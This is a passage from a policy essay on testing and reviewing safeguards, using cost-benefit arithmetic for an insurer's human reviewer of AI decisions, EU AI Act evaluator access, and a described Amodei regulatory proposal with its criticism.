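A government or company can adopt a control now, set a date for reviewing it, and test it in the meantime. Simple arithmetic shows why this can be better than either waiting or adopting the control for good. Let *q* be the chance that the control works, *B* its monthly benefit if it does, *C* its monthly cost and *K* the cost of a test that takes one month. If the control doesn't work, its benefit is zero and the organisation drops it. If it works, the organisation keeps it for another *N* months. The average gain from a trial is then

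***qB* − *C* − *K* + *q*(*B* − *C*)*N***

Suppose the insurer's handler costs $6,000 a month and, if review works, saves $10,800 a month by preventing 18 wrong decisions that would cost $600 each. The insurer thinks there is a 50% chance that review works. If it kept the handler for two years without a test, it would lose an average of $600 a month, or $14,400 in all. A test needs about 100 hours of expert time, which might cost $6,000. The insurer would lose an average of $6,600 in the trial month, including the test. It would then keep the handler only if review worked, gaining an average of $55,200 over the remaining 23 months. The average net gain would be about $48,600.

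The result depends on the test giving the right answer and on the insurer acting on it, and people often fail to act. A review date does little if the control continues when nobody does the review. The insurer could make a second reading of windscreen claims lapse unless somebody shows that it catches enough errors. Letting a safeguard against deaths lapse because an analyst missed a deadline would be reckless, so that kind of control should stay by default, and a named manager should have to explain the missing test. Governments also miss dates, as the EU's postponed duties show.

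### Matching the proof to the stakes

The same arithmetic justifies asking for less proof when the harm is severe and the control is cheap. If each wrong decision did $60,000 of damage, even a 1% chance of preventing 18 a month would be worth $10,800 a month, well above the handler's cost. A hospital could reasonably add such a check before it had any data.

Taken alone, this reasoning would justify almost any safeguard against a large enough disaster. The calculation also has to include the harm a control does, such as delaying treatment, and the other controls the same money could buy. High stakes also make a test more valuable, because relying on a safeguard that doesn't work would do so much harm.

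Expensive or intrusive controls need stronger evidence from the start. A rule that sends every claim to two people should require stronger evidence than a spending limit in software, even if both address the same error. The AI Act adjusts its duties mainly to the system's risk, and to some extent to the company's size. It doesn't vary the proof it requires according to how much a control costs or how uncertain its benefit is.

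### Access for outside evaluators

Outsiders need access to a control to test it. The amended AI Act lets the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, order companies to provide access to their AI systems, explain them and keep relevant data. The Office can also appoint independent experts. These powers cover systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, with some exceptions, and systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. Companies that refuse can face daily penalties of up to 5% of their average daily income or turnover.

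This resolves much of the concern about who controls the evidence, at least for the companies it covers. But access to a model is not enough to judge a control. Someone evaluating the insurer would also need the original drafts, the handlers' changes and a way to identify the right decisions. The AI Office could in principle request such records, but it is unclear whether it will have enough staff to analyse them. The amending law calls on the Commission to give it more people and money.

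Mandatory testing could also weaken an incentive not to test. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers, because an opposing lawyer could use the document in court. That gives an insurer one more reason not to test its reviewer. If the law made every insurer test, the careful ones would no longer be at a disadvantage. Lawmakers could also treat a company more leniently when it finds a weak control and promptly fixes it. The leniency would have to depend on the fix, or a company could use a bad test result to protect itself without correcting the fault.

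### Letting organisations remove controls that fail

Outside requirements can keep a control in place even after evidence that it works poorly, as with phishing training. Once Article 14 applies, a provider that found human oversight of its system useless would still have to design the system so that people could oversee it.

A better rule would let an organisation replace a required control if it could show that the alternative prevents at least as much harm. Similarly, the amended AI Act lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements for certain regulated products where another EU law gives equal or better protection. But that compares legal requirements, and comparing measured results would be more useful. It would also be easier to abuse, since a company that wants to spend less on reviewers has an incentive to design a test that favours the alternative. The regulator would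 therefore need to approve the test in advance, and someone independent would have to run it.

### The Amodei proposal

Several of these ideas appear in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He proposed mandatory risk assessments for the leading AI developers, outside testing, evaluators based inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

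David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The worry is reasonable. Anthropic already employs many people who assess risks, so a new duty to assess them would cost it relatively little, while a smaller company would have to build a team from nothing. A leading developer that helps to choose the tests can also favour those its own models pass. Casper and colleagues would have reason to share this concern, because they distrust evidence that the industry controls.

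But the same plan would put outsiders inside Anthropic and let a government stop its training runs. A company that wanted only to hinder its rivals could have found a less intrusive way. The motive also matters less than the details, which would determine who benefits. Legislators could exempt small developers, pay for evaluators with public money and let people without ties to the companies choose the tests.

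Where an evaluation fell on the scale of proof would depend largely on what the evaluators had to measure. If they tested only a model's capabilities, they might establish that it was dangerous without learning whether its safeguards worked. To learn that, they would need to run the same attacks with each safeguard switched on and off, and the law would have to allow them to do so.
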